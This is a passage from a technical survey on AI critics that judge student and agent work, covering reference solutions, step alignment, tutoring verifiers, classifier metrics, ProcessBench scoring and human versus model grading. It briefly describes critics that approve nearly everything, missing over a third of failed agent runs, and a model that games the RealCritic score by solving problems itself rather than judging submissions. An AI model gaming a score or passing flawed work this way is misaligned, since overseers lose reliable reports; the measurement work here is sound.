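Before supervised training, the model identified only 51 of 14,704 failed runs, and almost a tenth of its replies contained no readable verdict. Supervised training taught it to reject work. Reinforcement learning then more than halved its false alarms but hardly reduced its misses. It still missed more than a third of failed runs, which matters a lot if the critic's approval decides whether anyone checks the code.

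Accuracy also varied with the source of the tasks. It was 82% on SWE-Smith, the largest of three collections, and 62% on R2E-Gym, the smallest. Approving every R2E-Gym run would have given 68%. Hu and Chong suggest that accuracy may have been lower on R2E-Gym because it supplied less data.

The reward does not depend on the critic's explanation, and Hu and Chong have yet to examine whether the explanations are sound. They also plan to test whether reinforcement learning would work without the supervised stage. All the runs came from the same agent software and the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, so the critic may have learned signs of failure that are specific to that agent.

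## Checking against a reference solution

A critic that has a reference solution doesn't need to solve the problem. When the answer is a number, comparing final answers is usually enough for the verdict, so the main difficulty is finding and explaining the error. The critic has to match the steps of the submission to those of the reference, and some steps will have no match if the student took a different route.

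In the space-station problem, the student's second step gives the total number of rooms as 57 + 3x. The reference solution contains neither 57 nor x, but the step is correct. A critic that treated the first difference from the reference as the first error would mark step 1, where the student introduces x, instead of step 6, where the first error occurs. It would also mark correct algebraic solutions as wrong.

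### Separating the check from the reply

In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues split a maths tutor into two parts. A verifier compares the submission with a reference and produces an assessment. A second model reads the assessment and writes the reply. If s is the student's solution, ŝ the reference, v the assessment, H the conversation so far, k the background information and y the reply, then

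p(y, v | H, k) = p(v | s, ŝ) × p(y | H, k, v).

A tutor without this split has to find the error, choose a teaching strategy and word the reply all at once. The team thought this was why such tutors often accept wrong work.

The incorrect submissions were solutions from MathDial that GPT-3.5 had written. Teachers with an average of 12 years' experience marked the step containing the first error in 1,002 of them, covering 612 problems. They could see the reference solution, and they ignored later errors because these often follow from the first. A second teacher marked a tenth of the solutions, and agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). The solutions averaged about six steps, and most of the errors were in the first three. For correct submissions, the team had a model rephrase reference solutions as a student might.

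Daheim and colleagues compared three kinds of verifier:

- A *classifying* verifier outputs only a label, either correct or incorrect, or the number of the first-error step, with 0 for no error.
- A *describing* verifier writes one line about the first error.
- An *aligning* verifier pairs the student's steps with those of the reference and lists the steps that match, the ones that are missing and the ones that seem unnecessary.

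The table shows results for the classifying verifiers. The verdict score averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect submissions. The score for the first error is a micro F1, which equals accuracy when each solution has one label.

| Model | Verdict, no reference | Verdict, with reference | First error, no reference | First error, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
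| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024. With a reference, GPT-3.5 almost always judged correctly whether a solution was wrong, but often couldn't find the faulty step. Its verdict score of 0.97 is surprisingly high, because the paper describes the references as model-generated, and a wrong reference would make a verifier reject correct work. GPT-4o, a stronger model, later solved only 77% of these problems in tests by Srivatsa and colleagues. The references were probably more accurate than GPT-3.5's usual solutions.

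The small fine-tuned model gave the best verdicts without a reference but was poor at finding the error. It may have learned to recognise style, since the correct submissions were rephrased reference solutions and the incorrect ones were GPT-3.5's own attempts.

The team also tried asking about one step at a time and stopping at the first step the model called wrong. With a reference, this raised Llama 2 70B's score for the first error from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.36 and Llama 3's from 0.70 to 0.58. One weakness is that a single false alarm ends the search. If a model wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, it has a 73% chance of getting past the first three to an error in step 4.

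### Aligning the steps

The aligning verifier uses a modified version of the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed to line up protein sequences. Consider a problem from the paper. A café's breakfast plate has two eggs and twice as many strips of bacon as eggs. How many strips does the cook need for 14 plates? The reference has two steps:

- R1: Each plate has 2 × 2 = 4 strips.
- R2: The cook needs 14 × 4 = 56 strips.

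The student's solution, slightly condensed, has three:

- S1: Each plate has 2 + 2x strips, where x is the number of eggs.
- S2: Since x = 2, each plate has 2 + 2(2) = 6 strips.
- S3: The cook needs 6 × 14 = 84 strips.

A small language model first turns each step into a vector, and the software measures the similarity of two steps by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose the similarity is 0.93 for R2 and S3, 0.75 for R1 and S2, 0.70 for R1 and S1, and at most 0.55 for the other pairs.

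The algorithm then fills in a table, where F(i, j) is the score for aligning the first i reference steps with the first j student steps. The settings that worked best were a similarity threshold of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1 for leaving a step unmatched. If s is the similarity between reference step i and student step j, then

- if s ≥ 0.9, F(i, j) = F(i − 1, j − 1) + s;
- otherwise, F(i, j) is the largest of F(i − 1, j − 1) − 1 + s, F(i − 1, j) − 0.1 and F(i, j − 1) − 0.1.

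| | Start | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| R1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| R2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.63 |

Pairing R1 with S1 would give 0 − 1 + 0.70 = −0.30, while leaving both unmatched gives −0.20, so the algorithm leaves them unmatched. Below the threshold, pairing scores higher only if the similarity is above 0.8. The similarity between R2 and S3 passes the threshold, so pairing them gives −0.3 + 0.93 = 0.63.

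Finally, the algorithm traces its choices back from the bottom right corner. It matches R2 with S3, lists R1 as missing and lists S1 and S2 as unnecessary. This points to the right part of the solution, because the student miscalculated the number of strips per plate.

But the algorithm also matches 14 × 4 = 56 with 6 × 14 = 84, because the similarity depends on what the steps are about, not on whether the numbers are right. A correct solution that uses a different method would also have missing and unnecessary steps relative to the reference. The alignment therefore shows where two solutions differ, but the model that reads it still has to judge whether the difference is an error.

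The alignments were often wrong. On 30 pairs of solutions that people had aligned by hand, the best version placed 61% of the student's steps correctly, compared with 52% for pairing steps that calculate the same number and 44% for using random similarities.

### Do better checks produce better replies?

Teachers rated replies to 40 MathDial conversations without knowing who or what had written each reply. A reply was *targeted* if it pointed out the root cause of the mistake, *correct* if it was accurate and led towards the reference solution, and *actionable* if it gave the student something to do without revealing the full answer. The table also includes a verifier that only names a general type of error, as in the Bridge dataset.

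| Reply | Targeted | Correct | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teacher | 35.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no verifier | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5, error type | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-3.5, error description | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-3.5, step alignment | 57.5% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
| Flan-T5 3B, no verifier | 7.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Flan-T5 3B, error description | 20.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |

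On the bacon problem, GPT-3.5 without a verifier told the student that there was a small mistake, then repeated the wrong answers of 6 and 84 as if they were right. With an error description, it reminded the student that two eggs mean four strips and asked for a new total. With the alignment, it gave the solution. Replies based on the alignment may have been less actionable because the alignment puts the missing reference steps into the prompt, where the model can copy them.

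The human teacher instead asked a simpler question about cats and dogs. That is reasonable teaching, but it doesn't point out the mistake, so the ratings understate how good such replies are. The standard of correctness was also strict. Experts in the original MathDial study judged 98% of the human teachers' replies correct, compared with 45% here. When two or more teachers rated the same replies, they agreed only weakly, with kappas of 0.13 to 0.25. The gap between 30% and 57.5% is large enough to suggest a real benefit from checking first, but the ratings can't show whether descriptions or alignments are more accurate.

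A wrong assessment can also mislead the second model. Teachers judged 71% of GPT-3.5's error descriptions correct, and 82% of Llama 3's. When Llama 3's description was right, 82% of the second model's replies were targeted, compared with 42% when it was wrong. Llama 3's descriptions were right for 88% of problems with three-step reference solutions and 50% of those with five steps. The groups are small, but the results suggest that checking helps least on longer problems, which are likely the ones where students most need help.

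### A corrected copy of the student's solution

Srivatsa and colleagues dealt with different routes by replacing the reference with a corrected copy of the student's solution. To make the copy, they gave a model the problem, the original reference and the student's solution, and asked it to change only what was wrong in the student's solution. In the space-station problem, the student's solution first differs from its corrected copy at the error in step 6.

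They tested six models from 2024 on the 1,002 solutions that the teachers had marked and on 2,077 incorrect solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. The table gives the percentage of solutions for which each model correctly identified the step with the first error. Choosing a step at random would be right 18.3% of the time on the grade-school problems and 9.5% of the time on PRM800K.

| Model | Grade school, no reference | Grade school, reference | Grade school, corrected copy | PRM800K, no reference | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected copy |
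|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

On the grade-school problems, the reference raised GPT-4o's score by 9 points, and replacing it with a corrected copy of the submitted solution added only 1 more. The same replacement added 12 points for Llama 3 70B. It also helped GPT-4o more on PRM800K, where solutions are longer and can differ more from the reference. Google's LearnLM gained little from the corrected copy on either set. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that its training on finding mistakes had already taught it to use an ordinary reference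 well.

The scores probably understate what these models could do, because the models had to write only the step number, without working through the solution first. The experiment also used only incorrect submissions, so it doesn't show whether a reference leads models to find errors in correct solutions that take a different approach.

On the grade-school problems, about half of most models' wrong predictions were within one step of the error, compared with 32% for random guesses. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error too late in the solution. A misread condition can look reasonable when the student first writes it down and become obvious only when a later result makes no sense.

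### Why the mathematics model got worse

Qwen2.5-Math solved 83% of the grade-school problems and 87% of the harder problems from PRM800K, where it scored highest of any model. Yet when given a corrected copy, it did little better than chance at finding errors in grade-school solutions.

The main reason was that Qwen's corrections were poor. When people checked samples, about 70% of Qwen's were right, compared with more than 93% for each of the other models. In one problem, James turned 27 three years ago, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age. James will be 35 by then, so Matt will be 70 and is now 65. The student calls Matt's current age x but writes 2(x + 5) = 35, which makes James twice Matt's age.

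Qwen's copy changes this to x + 5 = 35/2, which is the same mistake in a different form. It then multiplies both sides by 2, incorrectly getting 2x + 10 = 70, solves for x = 30, and two lines later gives x = 65. The final answer now matches the reference, but the first error is still there. A critic that compares the student's solution with this copy could easily mark the next step as the error, because the right-hand side there has changed from 35 to 70. Qwen solved the same problem correctly when it had no student solution to follow.

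Qwen's score on the grade-school problems had already fallen from 45% to 30% with the ordinary reference, so faulty copies can't explain everything. On PRM800K, the same kind of reference raised its score. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that developers had tuned Qwen to solve problems, not to criticise solutions. In all six models, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in a student's attempt at it.

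### When the student stays close to the reference

A reference is much more useful when the student solves the problem the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Park, Lim and Lim (2026) tested models on grade-school problems in English and Korean, with a teacher's solution in the prompt. GPT-4o found the first error in 94.4% of 500 English solutions, a much higher rate than in the tests by Srivatsa and colleagues. But education specialists wrote the flawed solutions and were told not to depart entirely from the structure of the correct one. The solutions also averaged only 2.7 steps, so there were fewer steps to check.

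Park and colleagues also built a step aligner based on Needleman–Wunsch. Its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. But when the team added the alignments to the error-finding prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 46.2%, and the other ten models did worse too. The team thinks the placeholders for unmatched steps made it unclear where the error began.

This could happen in one of their problems, where a family catches 15 fish, releases 3 and cuts each remaining fish into 2 fillets. The student correctly adds up the 15 fish, then calculates 15 × 2 = 30. An aligner could list 15 − 3 = 12 as missing and match 15 × 2 with the reference's 12 × 2, which would make the first wrong step look acceptable. Alignments helped GPT-3.5 write replies in the earlier study, so they may be more useful for describing how a solution differs from the reference than for locating the first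 wrong step.

### Solving the problem first

If no reference is available, a critic can solve the problem and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that included mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions.

Without a reference, the share of answers the models called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a question and judging answers to it, once they accounted for two things. Their F1 score rewards correct approvals, and the models were better at recognising right answers than wrong ones whether or not they could answer the question. Before this adjustment, the link looked much stronger. On the exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91 where its own answer was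 right and 35 where it was wrong.

Using the model's own answer as the reference raised the correlation between how well models solve problems and how well they judge solutions by 0.35 on average. A developer can then choose a judge by how well it solves problems. However, the judge's mistakes in solving problems also carry over into its verdicts.

A simple calculation shows which verdicts suffer. Suppose the critic solves the problem correctly with probability g, whatever the student did, and approves a submission only if the answers match. It then rejects a correct submission whenever its own answer is wrong, so

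false-alarm rate = 1 − g.

It approves an incorrect submission only if it has made a mistake that leads to the same wrong answer. If m is the probability of such a match when both are wrong, then

miss rate = (1 − g)m.

With g = 0.9 and m = 0.3, the critic wrongly rejects 10% of correct submissions and accepts 3% of incorrect ones. Solving the problem first can therefore counter a critic's tendency to approve everything, but some students who solve hard problems correctly will have their solutions rejected.

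The miss rate rises when the critic and the student are prone to the same mistakes. MathDial is an extreme case because the student's answer to each problem is the wrong one that GPT-3.5 gave most often. If GPT-3.5 solved those problems before judging, its wrong answers would often match the student's.

The describing verifier in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* also worked this way, since its prompt included a solution by the same model. This may partly explain why Llama 3's descriptions got worse on longer problems. Even if the critic's own solution is correct, it can be hard to compare with the student's, because the student may have used a different method.

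A critic may not follow a reference even when it is reliable. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines models that judge answers to questions and fail to follow the reference because of their own knowledge. However, ignoring the reference is sometimes right, because the reference can be wrong, as it was for some of the physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined.

### Guiding a student through a coding task

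Programming tasks usually have many valid solutions, so comparing a student's code with a reference line by line isn't very useful. *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the reference as a checklist for the tutor. Its system, TRAVER, gives the tutor the main steps of a solution and the existing functions that the new code needs, while the student sees only the task.

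At every turn, the tutor estimates which items on the checklist the student already understands, then writes several possible replies that focus on the rest. A verifier, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the tutor sends the highest-scoring one.

The verifier learns from earlier tutoring sessions with simulated students. In a session of T turns, its target score for turn t is

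vₜ = max(vₜ₋₁ + wₜ, 0), with v₀ = 0 and wₜ = (1 − vₜ₋₁)(2oₜ − 1)/(T − t + 1),

where oₜ is 1 if the turn contributed to the student's eventual success and 0 if it did not. The labels come from unit tests on the code that the student writes after the session. If every turn counts as a success, the formula simplifies to vₜ = t/T, so the targets in an eight-turn session rise from 1/8 to 1. If no turn does, every target is 0.

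TRAVER's verifier therefore predicts progress towards working code. It doesn't judge the student's code or check whether the tutor's reply is true, so a false statement in a successful session can get a high target.

The team tested TRAVER on 100 Python tasks, with Mixtral, a 2023 model, as the student. The table gives the average pass rates on the final coding test.

| Tutor | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
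|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.7% | 34.9% |
| TRAVER without the verifier | 39.8% | 35.1% |
| TRAVER without the knowledge estimate | 41.7% | 35.8% |
| Full TRAVER | 43.7% | 39.3% |

The students passed 21.2% of the tests before tutoring and 51.9% when they received the tutor's reference information directly. Most of TRAVER's gain disappeared without the verifier, so choosing among replies seems to matter more than the knowledge estimate. The results varied a lot (the reported spread was 6.9 points for the full Llama version), so the smaller differences are uncertain.

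The same kind of simulated student supplied both the training labels and the final test, so the verifier could have learned what works on Mixtral in particular. Human evaluators gave some independent support, finding TRAVER better than the ordinary prompt at moving the student forward in 42% of comparisons and worse in 27%. But they read conversations with simulated students, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the tutor helps real students.

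## Measuring the accuracy of judgement

A critic classifies submissions as correct or incorrect, so the usual statistics for classifiers apply. In the formulas below, the positive case is an incorrect submission, because a critic's job is to find errors. To *flag* a submission is to call it incorrect. Some papers use the opposite convention. For example, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test on advanced proofs, counts a valid proof as positive, so its "true positive rate" is the share of valid proofs that a critic accepts.

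### Scoring the verdict

Every verdict has one of four outcomes:

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect submission | Error caught (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) |
| Correct submission | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

Suppose a critic catches 90% of incorrect submissions, raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones, and judges 1,000 submissions. If half of them are incorrect, it catches 450 incorrect submissions, misses 50, raises 25 false alarms and passes 475 correct submissions. If only a tenth are incorrect, it catches 90, misses 10, raises 45 false alarms and passes 855 correct submissions.

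| Measure | Formula | Half incorrect | A tenth incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/N | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Recall | TP/(TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | FP/(FP + TN) | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | 94.7% | 66.7% |
| F1 | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate)/2 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.85 | 0.75 |
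| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) | 0.85 | 0.74 |

N is the number of submissions. In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and pₑ is the share that would match if the critic gave out the same number of flags at random:

pₑ = [(TP + FP)(TP + FN) + (TN + FP)(TN + FN)]/N².

An accuracy figure doesn't show what share of the submissions were correct. Accuracy is higher in the last column, but a third of the flags there are wrong, and a program that approved every submission would score 90%. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a critic that flags everything gets a perfect score. A critic that approves everything has a perfect false-alarm rate, because that rate doesn't count misses. Precision doesn't count misses either, so a critic that flags one blatant error and approves everything else has a precision of 100%.

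F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It doesn't count true negatives, so it depends on which class is treated as positive. On the evenly split set, a critic that flags every submission has an F1 of 0.67 if incorrect submissions are the positive class, but 0 if correct ones are. The Matthews correlation treats the two classes alike, but it still changes with the proportion of correct submissions, and it doesn't show whether a critic's mistakes are mostly misses or false alarms.

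Kappa has the same two limits, but it can show when a high accuracy means little. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade another model's feedback on 150 student programs. GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time on whether the feedback mentioned at least one real issue, but kappa was only 0.22. The expert answered yes in 127 of the 150 cases, so always answering yes would have given 84.7% agreement.

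Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the mix, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge that will compare models. If x is the true share of incorrect submissions, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the critic flags a share

y = rx + f(1 − x).

A true difference of Δx between two groups therefore appears as a measured difference of (r − f)Δx. The critic in the example flags 47.5% of one set and 13.5% of the other, a gap of 34 points when the true gap is 40. The factor r − f, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so ranking judges by either measure gives the same order.

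The best judge for comparing groups may not be the best for marking work. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges look for 83 safety violations among 1,000 replies. Judge A catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy, but B has the higher accuracy and F1. A teacher who had to reread every flagged answer might prefer B because it raises 64 fewer false alarms, even though it misses 16 more violations. The choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which none of these measures takes into account.

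### Why the share of incorrect work matters

If π is the share of submissions that are incorrect, then

precision = πr/[πr + (1 − π)f].

The example critic's precision falls from 94.7% to 66.7% only because more of the submissions are correct, so there are more chances for false alarms. If 1% of the submissions were incorrect, precision would be 15%, and most students whose work the critic flagged would have submitted correct solutions.

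Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect submissions. This makes critics easier to compare, because a critic that always gives the same verdict is right only half the time. But precision measured on such a benchmark applies only to a class in which half the answers are wrong. If a critic has a precision of 94.7% and a false-alarm rate of 5% on the benchmark, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6%, with recall unchanged, to keep that precision in a class where a tenth of the answers are wrong. Benchmarks are therefore more useful if they report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, so that teachers can calculate the precision for their own class from its error rate.

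Even then, small benchmarks leave a lot of uncertainty. A false-alarm rate of 5% measured on 200 correct submissions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. For the class in which a tenth of submissions are wrong, precision could be anywhere from 56% to 83%. The calculation also assumes that the students' errors are as easy to detect as those in the benchmark.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests monitors that flag failed runs by AI agents. The share of runs that fail has a large effect on the share of alerts that are right. In one data set, 144 of 165 runs had failed, and about 98% of alerts were right at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At the same false-alarm rate, 25% of alerts would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs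 for human review, not replace it.

### The harmonic mean of two accuracies

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, introduced a different score that they also call F1. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the first-error step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes, the score is

H = 2ab/(a + b).

A critic that approves every solution locates none of the errors (a = 0) and passes all the correct solutions (b = 1). The ordinary average of a and b is then 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0. The harmonic mean is also 0 for a critic that flags every solution, because b = 0. Some critics come close to approving everything. One small coding model from 2024 passed every correct solution to grade-school problems but located only 7.7% of the errors, which gives an ordinary average of 54% and a harmonic mean of 14.3%.

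This is still the usual way to report ProcessBench results, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). Kong and colleagues call it "Balanced F1". Unlike ordinary F1, it doesn't depend on the proportion of submissions that are correct.

When a critic gives only a verdict, a coin toss scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is less impressive than it looks. The score also doesn't show whether the critic is less accurate on correct or incorrect submissions. A critic with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.72, as does one with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. If a tenth of the submissions are incorrect, the first critic has a precision of 40% and the second has a precision of 20%.

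### Scoring the location of the error

Tests of localisation usually require an exact match. If eᵢ is the labelled first-error step of flawed solution i and êᵢ is the critic's choice, the score is

(1/N) Σᵢ 1[êᵢ = eᵢ],

where N is now the number of flawed solutions. A random guess is right with probability 1/n for a solution of n steps, or 17% for six steps. If the test also accepts a neighbouring step, as SCRIT's did, and the error is equally likely to be anywhere, a random guess succeeds 44% of the time.

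The score also depends on how solutions are divided into steps. Longer steps make an exact match easier because there are fewer to choose from. Some models write many tiny steps and others write a few long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions again into steps of more consistent size.

Errors tend to cluster at certain positions in a solution, so a program can find some of them without reading the solution by always choosing the same position. Naagarajan and Streif test three such rules (always the first, middle or last step), choose the best on half of the data and score it on the other half. They report a method's *lift*, which is its accuracy minus that of the best rule.

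On ProcessBench, the best rule for guessing an error's location from position alone is right 16% to 23% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% for random guesses, so position is of little help in finding errors. In samples from the benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model located 52% of the errors in grade-school solutions, 33 points more than the rule, and 33% in the hardest set, 10.5 points more.

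On one set of failed customer-service runs by AI agents, always choosing the last step as the point of failure matches the label 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label marks the point where they did. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and could confirm a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66. On a subset of 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule based only on a step's position was right 44.2% of the time, close to the 42.5% for random guessing.

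PRM800K has a similar problem. Solutions in the test set from its main phase end at the first error, so a model could locate every error by always choosing the last step. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted only the 90 complete solutions in the earlier phase's test set as suitable for testing how well a model locates errors.

Exact match can also penalise a good critic. In a long proof, the first error may be a slip in notation, while a later step invalidates the argument. A critic that flags only the later step gets no credit. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end and label *recoverable* errors separately from the first *fatal* one.

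### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues measured how often critics give the right verdict for a wrong reason by scoring the same critiques twice, first on the verdict alone and then on whether the analysis also matched the experts'. On average, the eleven models they tested rejected 57.5% of the invalid proofs, but only 45.2% with an analysis that matched. About one in five correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation.

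In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from an older benchmark that scored only verdicts. The correctness of the verdict was a poor guide to the rating. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques had a right verdict and a low-quality analysis. The raters approved 78% of the critiques with wrong verdicts and only 68% of those with right ones. They may have credited useful analysis that led to the wrong conclusion, or some of the labels may have been wrong.

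A critic's explanations can also improve without a visible change in its verdict score, as happened when Shao and colleagues began to reward their critic for sound analyses.

When a submission has several errors, a single mark for the explanation isn't enough. Koutcheme and colleagues used a rubric that covers whether the feedback mentions all the real issues, whether it mentions at least one, and whether it avoids inventing any. The first and last criteria are close to recall and precision for individual claims.

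### Grading by people

Expert graders can assess an explanation directly, but they often disagree. For ProcessBench, three people with doctoral-level mathematical training marked each solution with access to a reference solution. If the three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of all solutions. Among the remaining flawed solutions, the first three experts had all chosen the same step for 66.7% of the grade-school problems but only 47.8% of the hardest ones. For correct solutions, the corresponding figures were 95.9% and 80.1%. Some of the gap between flawed and correct solutions is expected, because experts who agree that a solution is flawed can still choose different steps.

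Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the solutions hardest to judge. Scores on the rest may therefore overstate how well a critic would do on ordinary work of the same difficulty.

Disagreement between experts also limits a perfect critic's score. Suppose two experts each find the right step 80% of the time, make mistakes independently, and never choose the same wrong step. They agree with each other on 64% of solutions, but a perfect critic agrees with each of them on 80%, so a critic can agree with an expert more often than another expert does. A critic that scores above 80% against one expert's labels must be repeating some of that expert's mistakes.

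People agree much more when judging short answers than when judging explanations. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 short answers as correct or incorrect, with a kappa of 0.95. In *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), three researchers rated AI feedback on computing assignments against 16 criteria, such as how specific it was and whether it contradicted the student's work. They had a Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders, of 0.637 on the first 16 pieces of feedback.

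One way to make human grading easier is to ask about a single claim instead of the whole solution. In Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, models write mathematics problems, answer them and criticise each other's answers. When the judging models disagree about a criticism, a person decides whether it is right. Doubtful decisions go to a second person, and a third breaks any tie. This method checks whether the errors a critic reports are real, but it misses any error that no critic reports.

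### Grading by another model

A model can grade explanations reliably if it has an expert's analysis to compare them with. In Kong and colleagues' test, such a grader agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. Without an expert's analysis, the grader has to find the errors itself. When GPT-4 graded feedback for Koutcheme and colleagues, it had a reference solution but no list of the bugs. It approved about half of the feedback that the expert considered incomplete and about half of the feedback that contained invented issues. This 2024 result comes from an older model, but it shows that a grader can share the weakness of the critic it assesses.

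Agreement also depends on the type of question. On the 400 short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.97 and 0.93). *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model graders with 12 people on 24 explanations of program failures. The models and people agreed well on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but less on whether it was brief enough, which the people also disagreed about among themselves.

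Fine-tuning can make a model grader agree more closely with particular people. Qian and colleagues found that prompted models agreed poorly with their coders on the quality of feedback. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, GPT-4.1 matched 79.8% of the coders' labels, with a kappa of 0.686. This is slightly above the coders' kappa with each other, 0.637, but it doesn't show that the model grades better than people. The two figures come from different pieces of feedback, and most labels are not a consensus because the three coders split the labelling after the first 16 pieces. The coders could also see another model's opinion when checking for false statements, so their labels were not fully independent of AI.

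The same caution applies to Marro and colleagues' finding that replacing the human adjudicators, even with GPT-3.5, barely changed the ranking of eight models (rank correlations of at least 0.98). The human adjudicators were allowed to use language models. A ranking of models with very different abilities can also stay nearly the same despite many mistakes in individual judgements.

### Grading by the correction

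*RealCritic* instead judges critiques by the corrections they lead to. The critic writes a critique and a corrected solution, and the score is the share of corrections that reach the right final answer. No expert has to read the critique, and a vague or misleading analysis should lead to fewer right answers. But the human ratings in *RealCritic* compare critique quality with verdicts, so they don't show how well this score agrees with experts.

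A model can get a high score without judging the submissions. It can approve everything, which scores about 50% because about half of the submissions are correct, or it can ignore the submission and solve the problem itself. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage the latter, but a model's score still needs to be compared with how often it solves the problems alone. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.6% on grade-school problems, far above 50%, but it solved 93.4% alone. On college mathematics, it scored 49.1%, which is better than the 40.1% it solved alone but slightly worse than approving everything. Averaged over eight tests, only two of the six models, all from 2024, scored higher than both approving everything and solving the problems alone.

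The score also combines fixing incorrect solutions with leaving correct ones alone. If half the solutions in a test are correct, a critic that fixes 30% of the incorrect solutions and spoils none of the correct ones scores 65%. A critic that fixes 60% of the incorrect solutions and spoils 30% of the correct ones gets the same score, although it would be much worse for a student with a correct solution.

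## How well current models judge submitted work

When the right answer is known, models can now check a submission's final answer almost perfectly. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check 800 answers to Olympiad problems. It accepted 1 of the 275 answers that people had marked wrong and rejected 8 of the 525 they had marked right. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a much smaller model, a version of GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, gave the same grade as Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.25% of 2,000 answers.

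Models are less accurate when they have to judge the reasoning. The size of the drop depends largely on where the errors come from and whether the model has a reference solution.

### School mathematics

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces MRBench, a benchmark built from 192 conversations in the MathDial and Bridge datasets. Each conversation stops at the point where the student makes a mistake or gets confused, and seven models wrote the tutor's next message. Four trained annotators then rated the replies on eight qualities. Two of these concern judgement: whether the reply recognises the mistake, and whether it points to the right place. The table gives the percentage of replies that received a clear "yes" on each.

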